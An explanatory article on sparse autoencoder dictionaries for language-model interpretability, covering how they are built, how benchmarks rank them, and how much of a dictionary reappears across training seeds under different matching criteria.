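# How seeds, samples and settings affect rankings of sparse dictionaries

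## What are sparse dictionaries, how are they ranked, and where does chance enter?

A sparse dictionary is a list of directions in a neural network's activation space. Almost any activation vector the network computes is close to a weighted sum of just a few of them. Researchers build these dictionaries because raw activations are hard to interpret. Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one). In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that researchers often use to test these methods, that vector has 2,304 entries, and a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. A direction that mixes many entries sometimes responds to one recognisable thing, such as French text or female names.

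Researchers usually learn the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network that rewrites an activation vector as a sparse weighted sum of learned directions. The set of directions in one trained SAE is its dictionary. Each unit of the SAE, with its own encoder and decoder vectors, is a latent. Many papers call these units features, but here "feature" means a concept or direction in the language model itself, which a latent may or may not capture.

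Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so researchers use indirect scores. The most widely used suite of these is *SAEBench*, for which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a later audit by one of the suite's co-authors, describes a field that progresses through small comparisons, such as a different penalty or activation function, with later work building on whichever variant won. Those comparisons usually rest on one training run per design and one evaluation per run, so later work may build on a variant that won because of a lucky seed.

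### How an SAE works

For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

W and b are the weights and biases of the encoder. The activation function σ sets most entries to zero, and f holds the activations of the latents. The columns of the decoder matrix D are the dictionary, c is a bias, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower a loss:

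L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more latents become active or as their activations get stronger, and λ sets its weight. Lowering one term tends to raise the other, because having more active latents makes it easier to reconstruct the input accurately.

A small example has an activation with two entries, x = (3, 4), and a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors as its rows, with biases of −4, −5 and −0.05, and c is zero. The encoder's sums, called pre-activations, are −1, −1 and 4.95. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives f = (0, 0, 4.95). The reconstruction is (2.97, 3.96) and the squared error is 0.0025. If the penalty is the sum of the entries of f and λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.0025 + 0.495 = 0.4975. The first two latents could reconstruct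 x exactly, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but the penalty would bring the loss to 0.7, which is higher than the loss with one active latent.

An activation of exactly 5 on the third latent would have given a perfect copy, but with a slightly higher total loss (0.5). The penalty therefore pushes the activation below its correct value. This shrinkage is a main reason for the newer designs.

The original ReLU SAE uses the L1 penalty from the example. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) criticises this penalty because it punishes the size of activations as well as their number. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to language models. In the example with zero biases, the pre-activations are 3, 4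 and 5, so TopK with k = 1 keeps the 5 and reconstructs x exactly. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. The JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes any value below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

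The Matryoshka SAE changes the loss and can use an activation function from another design. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) fix the order of the latents and require the first m₁ to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss sums the errors of all these nested reconstructions, which pushes early latents to capture general concepts and lets later ones specialise.

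### What the scores measure

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖x − x̂‖². Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary reconstructs, computed as one minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean activation. SAEBench also reports loss recovered, which measures how well the language model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x inside it. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as it does with x, and 0 means it predicts as badly as it does with the activation set to zero.

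Comparing reconstruction makes sense only at similar L0, and even then it can mislead. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with a single active latent per input and have no interesting structure. The other scores are meant to measure what people want from a dictionary.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents encode a known concept. For a yes/no task such as deciding whether a text is in French, the evaluator picks the k latents whose mean activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then fits a logistic regression (a linear classifier) to those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on held-out texts. SAEBench averages this score over 35 tasks from five datasets and focuses on k = 1.

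The larger variant, sae-probes, grew out of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which collected 113 yes/no datasets to test whether probes on SAE latents beat ordinary probes (on average they did not). Sae-probes also picks latents by mean difference, but it adds an L1 penalty to the regression and tunes its strength by cross-validation. It reports accuracy and AUC, the probability that the probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one.

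Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one SAEBench task the training texts are biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so the classifier can use gender as a stand-in for profession. The evaluator then ablates (sets to zero) the N latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

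If ablation lifts accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

To compute targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which requires no planted bias, the evaluator trains one probe for each of several related classes, such as professions, and ablates the N latents that matter most to one probe. TPP is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the others' accuracy. If ablating the "attorney" latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 2, TPP is 0.18.

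RAVEL ("Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models") tests how edits to a dictionary's latents change the language model's answers. The evaluator copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and then continues running the model. With a good dictionary, such an edit can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same, and the headline disentanglement score is the mean of the two.

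The autointerp score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent is active. SAEBench adapts its pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). One model, the explainer, reads texts on which the latent is active and writes a short description. A second model, the scorer, is given only that description and new texts. In detection, the version closest to SAEBench's, the scorer predicts whether each text as a whole activates the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent, and in the older simulation method, it predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. Scores with the same name can be on different scales. SAEBench reports accuracy, while *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) computes both detection and fuzzing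 scores as an AUC.

Two SAEBench metrics are narrower. Feature absorption measures how much a general latent fails to activate where it should because a more specific latent activates in its place. Unlearning measures whether suppressing latents can remove hazardous biology knowledge without harming other knowledge.

### Where chance and arbitrary choice enter

Two dictionaries can score differently for reasons unrelated to their design. The table lists where this can happen, using SAEBench's practice as the example.

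| Source of variation | What can differ | SAEBench's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random numbers at the first training step | The decoder starts as the transpose of the encoder |
| Data order | The sequence in which activations arrive | Random draws from a buffer of 250,000 activations, identical for every SAE |
| Training data | Which texts, and how many | 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public text collection |
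| Checkpoint | The point in training at which the researcher takes the dictionary | The end of training, with earlier checkpoints for some TopK and ReLU runs |
| Evaluation sample | Which latents and texts enter the score | For autointerp, 1,000 latents with 14 test texts each |
| Evaluator model | The language model that writes and applies descriptions | GPT-4o-mini |
| Metric settings | k, N, and the details of probe training | N = 20 in the main SCR and TPP results, from a sweep of 5 to 500 |
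| Training hyperparameters | Learning rate, batch size, width, target sparsity | Learning rate 0.0003, batches of 2,048, three widths, six target L0 values |

A training run is one complete training of one dictionary, and a training seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices. In some studies the seed sets only the initial weights. In others it also sets the data order, so a difference between seeds could come from either. Evaluation can involve random choices too, and reseed noise is the spread in scores when one fixed dictionary is scored repeatedly with different evaluation seeds. Reseed noise doesn't measure how the score would change if the dictionary were trained again.

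SAEBench has only about one run for each combination of settings, since seven designs, three widths, six target sparsities and two language models make 252 combinations and the suite contains "over 200" SAEs. The range of sparsities helps somewhat, because a design that leads at all six targets has done so in six separate runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Giving every SAE the same data in the same order also helps, provided the order favours all designs equally. If it favours one design over another, that advantage is present in every comparison between them.

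Chance affects evaluation in a similar way. Karvonen and colleagues list determinism as one of their requirements for a metric. Fixing the evaluation seed produces the same number every time, but that number still depends on which 1,000 latents the seed selects.

Other entries in the table are choices, and some have no obviously right answer. The clearest case is N, the number of latents to ablate in SCR and TPP. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced both metrics in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They raised N until the SAEs differed significantly, and called the best value an open problem. Choosing N partly because it produces differences is a little worrying for a ranking. Chanin treats N = 10 as the canonical setting, while the main results in the SAEBench paper use N = 20.

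Training recipes also affect rankings, sometimes even that of the baseline design. In the web guide to *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) initially reported that ReLU SAEs had relatively little feature absorption. After they improved their ReLU training, the same design had the most absorption of all. They suspect that the early result came from a large share of dead latents, which never activate.

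Describing such variation takes a few statistical terms:

- The standard deviation is the typical distance of scores from their mean: the square root of the sum of squared distances divided by n − 1, for n scores.
- The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A standard deviation of 0.02 is a CV of 2.5% around a mean of 0.80 and 20% around a mean of 0.10, so metrics with scores near zero look very noisy on this measure.
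- The Spearman rank correlation (ρ) compares two orderings: +1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse, around 0 for no relation. With only four dictionaries, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

### Same latents or same score?

A second run can replicate a dictionary result by learning the same latents or by getting the same score, and it can do either without the other. Researchers check whether the latents are the same by matching, which pairs the latents of two dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular).

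Suppose each activation has two entries and the activations are spread evenly around a circle centred on zero. Run A learns four latents that point right, left, up and down. With ReLU and no biases, almost every input activates exactly two of them, such as right and up, and the reconstruction is perfect. Run B learns the same cross turned by 45 degrees, and also has an L0 of 2 and an explained variance of 1. But no latent in run A has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any latent in run B. Both crosses also have the same average loss, so the initial weights determine which one a run learns. Real activations are much less symmetrical, and it would take experiments to find out how often something similar happens with them.

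In the reverse case, runs C and D both learn exactly the decoder vectors of the earlier dictionary, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), so matching gives perfect agreement. The third latent's bias is −0.05 in run C, as before, and −1 in run D. On the input (3, 4), run D's third latent has an activation of 4, the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), and the squared error is 1, which is 400 times the error in run C.

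The kind of agreement that matters depends on the use. A researcher who publishes a finding about one particular latent wants that latent to recur in other runs. Someone choosing between TopK and JumpReLU can accept different latents in each run, as long as the gap in scores persists. Paulo and Belrose, whom Chanin cites, found that only about 30% of latents recur when the seed changes, but that figure doesn't measure how much the scores change.

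## How much of a dictionary reappears when only the seed changes?

Training the same SAE twice from different seeds gives two sets of directions. Published estimates of the share that appears in both range from under 2% to over 90%, partly because the SAEs themselves differ and partly because researchers count shared directions differently.

### Pairing latents that have no order

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary. Swapping latents 5 and 9, along with their encoder rows, biases and decoder columns, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A comparison by position would find almost nothing in common between a dictionary and a shuffled copy of itself, so researchers must first work out which latents in run A correspond to which in run B.

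They start from a table of the cosine similarity between every latent in one run and every latent in the other. For two tiny dictionaries with three latents each, it might look like this:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest number in each row. A1 is matched to B1 (0.95), A2 also to B1 (0.85), and A3 to B3 (0.75). The mean is 0.85, and with a threshold of 0.7 all three latents in run A have a match. Matching from run B instead takes the largest number in each column. B1 and B3 are still above the threshold, but B2's highest value is 0.40, so only two of run B's three latents have a match.

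One-to-one assignment uses each latent only once and picks the pairing with the largest total. Three latents in each dictionary allow six pairings. The largest total is 2.00, from A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3. The pairing A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 keeps the closest pair in the table, A1–B1, but totals 1.90. A1 is therefore matched with B2, at 0.40, instead of the nearly identical B1. The mean falls to 0.67, and two of the three pairs pass the threshold.

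The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing of 16,384 latents without checking every possible one, which would be infeasible, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, reported on its blog that a standard implementation took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory for 131,000 latents. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less computation.

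The two methods disagree in the toy table because A1 and A2 are both most similar to the same latent in run B. This seems to be rare in real dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tried both methods and got essentially the same share of recurring latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sets of matched latents directly and found that the number of latents in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, was 0.978.

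### Three ways to measure agreement

Paulo and Belrose pair latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

The 0.7 threshold has a loose empirical basis. In EleutherAI's blog post, an early version of the same study, latents with the same partner in both pairings had an average cosine of 0.72, and latents with two different partners averaged 0.33. A cut at 0.7 removed over 99% of the latents with two different partners. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reached the same threshold with a different experiment, which added latents from a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents one at a time to a dictionary with 768. Latents with no neighbour above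 0.7 in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, which suggests that they carried something new. For two Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, however, the paper used a threshold of 0.4.

A second measure does without a threshold. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, define the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) as the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing of decoder vectors:

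PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/F) · max over M of Σ |cos(a, b)|

F is the number of latents in each dictionary, M ranges over all one-to-one pairings, and the sum runs over the pairs (a, b) in M. Because the formula uses absolute values, two vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average over all pairs of runs.

The toy table has a PW-MCC of 0.67. PW-MCC is an average, so very different results can produce the same value. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that every matched pair of latents has a cosine of 0.80, in which case every latent passes a threshold of 0.7. It could also mean that 76% of the latents are identical in the two dictionaries and the rest have a cosine of only 0.16.

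Gerasimov and colleagues score individual latents. They pick one run as an anchor and check, for each of its latents, how many of the N other runs contain a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability of latent i is

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a match for latent i) / N

They call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment N is 95, so a stable latent has a match in at least 91 of the other runs and an unstable one in at most 4. The mean of p̂ over all the anchor's latents is the share of them that have a match in another run, averaged over the other runs, so it can be compared with a percentage from a single pair of runs if both use the same matching criterion.

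### What chance alone produces

Two dictionaries of random directions would also agree a little. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions follows roughly a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is 0.036. Nearest-neighbour matching picks the largest of F such cosines, and the largest of F normal draws lies about √(2 ln F) standard deviations above the mean. The best match available by chance is therefore about

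√(2 ln F / d)

For F = 16,384 and d = 768, ln F is 9.70, so the formula gives √(19.4 / 768), or about 0.16. This is slightly too high at this size, and a more accurate approximation gives about 0.14.

A cosine of 0.7 is over 19 standard deviations from zero in this space, so random directions essentially never pass the threshold, and counts of shared latents don't need to be corrected for such chance matches. Averages like PW-MCC do need a correction for chance, which depends on the width of the dictionary and the dimension of the activations.

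Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives a more exact random baseline, which comes within 0.03% of measured values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions, and reports agreement between seeds as a multiple of it. For TopK SAEs on a small 128-dimensional transformer trained on a modulo-113 task, the mean nearest-neighbour cosine between seeds levelled off at 0.73. This is 2.44 times the random baseline, which is therefore about 0.30. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the same cosine would be roughly five times the random baseline.

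A 2026 workshop paper, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (later retitled *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*), compares each stability score it reports with its own null, the value that the same metric gives for random dictionaries. With a small compute budget and stored activations, an SAE's reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of the decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of the null. Longer training raised the agreement between decoder vectors, but agreement in when the latents fire and what they do lagged behind.

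The paper also treats the scores of different pairs of runs as dependent. Nine runs make 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so one odd run affects eight scores. An error bar calculated as if the 36 scores were independent would be too narrow.

Random directions are a lenient null because they involve no training. As a stricter control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of thresholds, the stable share fell sharply, and most latents were unstable. The agreement between SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 therefore depends on what the language model has learned, not just on the SAE training procedure.

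Training choices can also inflate agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose think that another group's success in matching Gemma Scope latents across neighbouring layers probably depended on this shared seed. Liu found that restarting dead latents during training raised agreement between seeds to 0.888 at epoch 10, but agreement then fell below the level of runs without restarts, so measuring only at epoch 10 would have overstated reproducibility.

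### One pair of runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose gave every SAE the same data in the same order and changed only the initial weights. Their main dictionaries are TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens of The Pile to reconstruct the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model from EleutherAI.

By the strict criterion, one run shared 42% of its latents with the other. The cosine similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common. *Research update sparse autoencoder features are bimodal*, an early LessWrong post, had described a similar split when comparing dictionaries of different sizes and initialisations, with at most 8,192 latents.

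The blog version of the study gives 53% where the paper gives 42%, although the layer, width, number of training tokens and criterion all appear to be the same. Either a different pair of seeds or some unreported detail moved the figure by 11 percentage points, a large difference for a number that people quote to two digits.

The paper then compares all 36 pairs among nine SAEs, the original two and seven newly trained ones. About 35% of the latents in a run had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of finding a match in each of the other runs, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have no match in all eight. So some latents must recur in nearly every run and others in hardly any.

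The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. A power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. They conclude that some latents would never have a counterpart among a small number of runs, but nine runs are too few to show what would happen with hundreds.

The roughly 30% figure Chanin cites comes from an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta. Both the language model and the dictionary width changed, so we can't tell from this number alone which of them lowered the overlap. Paulo and Belrose varied the settings separately on Pythia-160M. Overlap fell with wider dictionaries and with larger k, and rose with longer training. The 0.7 threshold doesn't fully explain the width effect. In the blog version, over 30% of latents in the 131,000-latent dictionary still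 failed when the only requirement was that the encoder and decoder pairings agree.

Overlap also depends on which part of the language model the SAEs are trained on. In Pythia-160M, it was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. SAEs on feedforward outputs overlapped more than SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small open model, but not in Pythia.

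The comparison between architectures bears most directly on rankings. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, also overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each has 16,384 latents and a k of 64, and was trained on a billion tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text. As in Paulo and Belrose's study, every run received the activations in the same order and only the initial weights differed. Comparing each latent with the other 95 runs gives a fairly precise estimate of its probability of reappearing. If the true probability is one half, for instance, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.05.

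The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The paper describes the region in between as thinly populated, but for this type of SAE it reports 52.2% stable and 9.8% unstable latents, which leaves 38% between the two cut-offs. For the overall mean to be 0.75, those latents must average around 0.6.

They then compared designs at the same layer and width. "Vanilla" is the original ReLU SAE, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k.

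| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Vanilla | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
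| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, and the results at a fixed L0 are consistent with that. At around 60 active latents, the ReLU SAE explains 83.3% of the variance and has almost no unstable latents, while TopK explains 89.2% but has nearly 10% unstable latents. Within TopK, every increase in k improves reconstruction but makes the dictionary less stable.

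Stability doesn't come only from poor reconstruction, since designs with similar explained variance can differ in how many latents are unstable. ReLU with an L0 of 91 and TopK with an L0 of 32 explain almost the same variance (0.856 and 0.862), but 0.6% of latents are unstable for ReLU and 5.3% for TopK. JumpReLU with an L0 of 93 explains exactly as much variance as TopK with an L0 of 80, with about a third as many unstable latents. In both pairs, the more stable design uses more active latents per input, and ReLU uses nearly three times as many as TopK.

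BatchTopK and TopK have nearly the same results, and small gaps elsewhere in the table shouldn't count for much. A separate table in the same paper gives TopK results across models, layers and widths. For GPT-2 at layer 7 with 16,384 latents, it lists 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable latents, against the 9.8% and 52.2% above. The stable share comes from so many latents and runs that differences between seeds can't easily explain a gap of over seven points, so the set-ups probably differed. The gaps between ReLU and TopK are much larger than this one.

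That second table also complicates Paulo and Belrose's finding about width, because wider dictionaries often agree less, but not always. In Gemma-2-2B, the stable share falls at all three tested layers as the dictionary grows from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, including from 68.1% to 50.9% at layer 18. With wider dictionaries, the unstable share rises from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but drops from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

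### Why the figures run from under 2% to over 90%

The high end of the range comes from earlier work on ReLU SAEs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared dictionaries from different seeds at layer 6 of GPT-2 small by nearest-neighbour cosine. Ordinary SAEs learned similar latents each time, even though changing the seed also changed the training data. SAEs trained end to end, to preserve the language model's output instead of reconstructing the activation, learned quite different latents. Adding a penalty for errors in later layers' activations restored the agreement. At the time, seed dependence therefore seemed to be a problem with one unusual training objective.

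*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives the low end of the range, from TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds.

| Study | Language model | SAE type and width | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues; Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | ReLU, various | Similar decoder vectors | Over 90%, according to Paulo and Belrose |
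| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, 16,384 | Nearest decoder vector at 0.7 or more | About 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK, 32,768 | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both at 0.7 or more | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK, 131,000 | The same strict criterion | 30% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | TopK, 16,384 | Nearest decoder vector above 0.7 | Under 10% |
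| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | TopK, 16,384 | Strict criterion, with both cosines above 0.7 | Under 2% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | TopK, 16,384 | PW-MCC | About 0.80 |

The share of latents that recur can change several-fold with the matching criterion alone. Jedryszek and Crook apply more than one measure to the same dictionaries, and at least in their weaker-matching SAEs, requiring the encoder and decoder to agree removes most of the matches. The difference is starker in their SAEs on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48.3% of latents had a decoder neighbour above 0.7 but only 1.7% met the strict criterion, so either figure could accurately be reported as the share that recur.

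This can't explain the whole gap between the 75% in Gerasimov and colleagues and the 42% in Paulo and Belrose. The encoder and decoder cosines in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs are strongly correlated, so dropping the encoder requirement would probably add much less there than on MNIST. Their dictionaries are also twice as wide as those in Gerasimov and colleagues, and come from a different language model, a different part of the network and different text. Nobody has changed these things one at a time, so we can't say how much of the 33-point gap each one explains.

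Paulo and Belrose offer two explanations for the agreement above 90%, that the earlier SAEs had fewer latents and that they used ReLU instead of TopK. The second explanation is much stronger. The dictionary of Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, and about 26,000 of them were alive after training. In the ReLU rows of Gerasimov and colleagues, where the width is fixed, 81% of latents are stable and 0.3% are unstable, so an overlap above 90% is quite plausible. The early reports of seed robustness were probably right about the SAEs tested, but they don't carry over to the TopK designs that became popular afterwards.

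The result below 2% needs another explanation, because Paulo and Belrose also used TopK SAEs with a strict criterion and found 42%. The average nearest-neighbour cosine in Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries was at most 0.32, while chance would give a little under 0.2 for 16,384 latents in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions. Agreement between these dictionaries was therefore not very far above chance, as in the short training runs in the null-calibration paper. It is reasonable to suspect too little training, but Jedryszek and Crook didn't vary the training length to check.

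Adding an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, raised the strictly shared portion of living latents from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also killed around 90% of the dictionary. With a k of 40, the number of living latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore grew far less than their percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and they leave the comparison with an ordinary SAE of that size to future work.

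Song and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with three seeds each. TopK and BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC, above the standard ReLU SAE, which is the reverse of the order in the other two studies.

The averaging probably accounts for part of this, because PW-MCC gives a latent that rarely fires as much weight as one that fires constantly. In a TopK dictionary, Song and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 for latents that fire at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequent group. Their ReLU dictionaries contain many more of these rare latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their ReLU SAEs with an extra loss term that revives dead latents, which may have kept so many rare latents from forming.

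The choice of settings may also matter. For each design, Song and colleagues swept the hyperparameters and kept the configuration with the highest PW-MCC. This shows how consistent each design can get, but it doesn't hold L0 or explained variance equal between designs. Testing these explanations would require scoring the same ReLU and TopK dictionaries with both PW-MCC and reappearance probability, with and without the rarest latents. Until then, results on GPT-2, where both studies count latents above a threshold, support the claim that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs, but results on Pythia-160M, where Song and colleagues average over the whole dictionary, count against it.

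## Why do runs settle on different latents, and does it matter?

Different sets of directions can have the same loss, as the two crosses do in the circle example. The initial weights then determine which set a run learns.

### Many dictionaries with the same error

The simplest case is data that vary along a single line. Delisle and Tan (2026) prove in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct such data perfectly if the space has at least three dimensions, the dictionary has at least four latents and k is at least 2.

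Suppose every activation has the form (a, 0, 0), with a positive. Run A learns the directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), and run B learns (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). In each run both latents activate with strength a, the sideways parts cancel, and the sum is exactly (a, 0, 0). Both runs have an L0 of 2 and no error, but every latent in run A has a cosine of only 0.25 with every latent in run B. Here the directions tilt 60 degrees away from the line, but any tilt below 90 degrees works, which is why there are infinitely many solutions. (If a can also be negative, each dictionary needs the two opposite directions as well, hence the four latents.)

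A single latent pointing along (1, 0, 0) would also reconstruct the data, with a total activation of a instead of 2a. TopK limits the number of active latents but not their strength, so its loss is zero either way. An L1 penalty is twice as high for the tilted pair. This may be one reason why ReLU SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs on GPT-2.

Delisle and Tan tested this by adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and training five seeds at each strength. Among the 50 latents whose removal most increases the language model's loss, the share with a match in another run rose from 6.4% without the penalty to 94.9% with the strongest penalty, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Across the whole dictionary, the share rose only from 45.8% to 57.3%. The single-line case therefore explains the most influential latents well, but most of the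 disagreement in the rest of the dictionary must have another cause.

Real activations can lie close to a single line. Language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few token positions, and these can make one direction account for most of the variance. That direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2 and 70% in Gemma-2-9B. Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 latents per dictionary that point partly along it, like the tilted pairs above. At most 2.6% of these latents had a match in another run.

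However, a trained dictionary can't readily switch from one such solution to another. Delisle and Tan retrained only the latents near the dominant direction, from 40 new random starts across eight models. None came within 1% of the error that the original latents reached with the same number of steps. The rest of the dictionary had presumably adapted to the first solution.

### A shared subspace instead of shared latents

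Gerasimov and colleagues propose a similar explanation for subspaces of more than one dimension. Suppose 20 features of a language model all lie in the same plane. Any two non-parallel directions in that plane span it, so an SAE can rebuild the same part of an activation from many different pairs. Separate runs could then learn the same plane without sharing any direction in it.

They tested this on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. They trained TopK SAEs on these activations with several seeds. The latents for the 80 unrelated features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true features. Those for the 20 crowded features reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces they spanned were clearly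 more similar across seeds than random subspaces.

That 0.25 doesn't quite fit the picture of latents rotating within a plane. Every direction in a plane has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one of four evenly spaced directions, so if the SAEs had spread 20 latents around the plane, almost all of them would have had a match. The learned latents must either bunch together or lean partly out of the plane. The experiment does show that crowding features into a small subspace makes latents unstable, but the process is more complicated than a free choice of axes.

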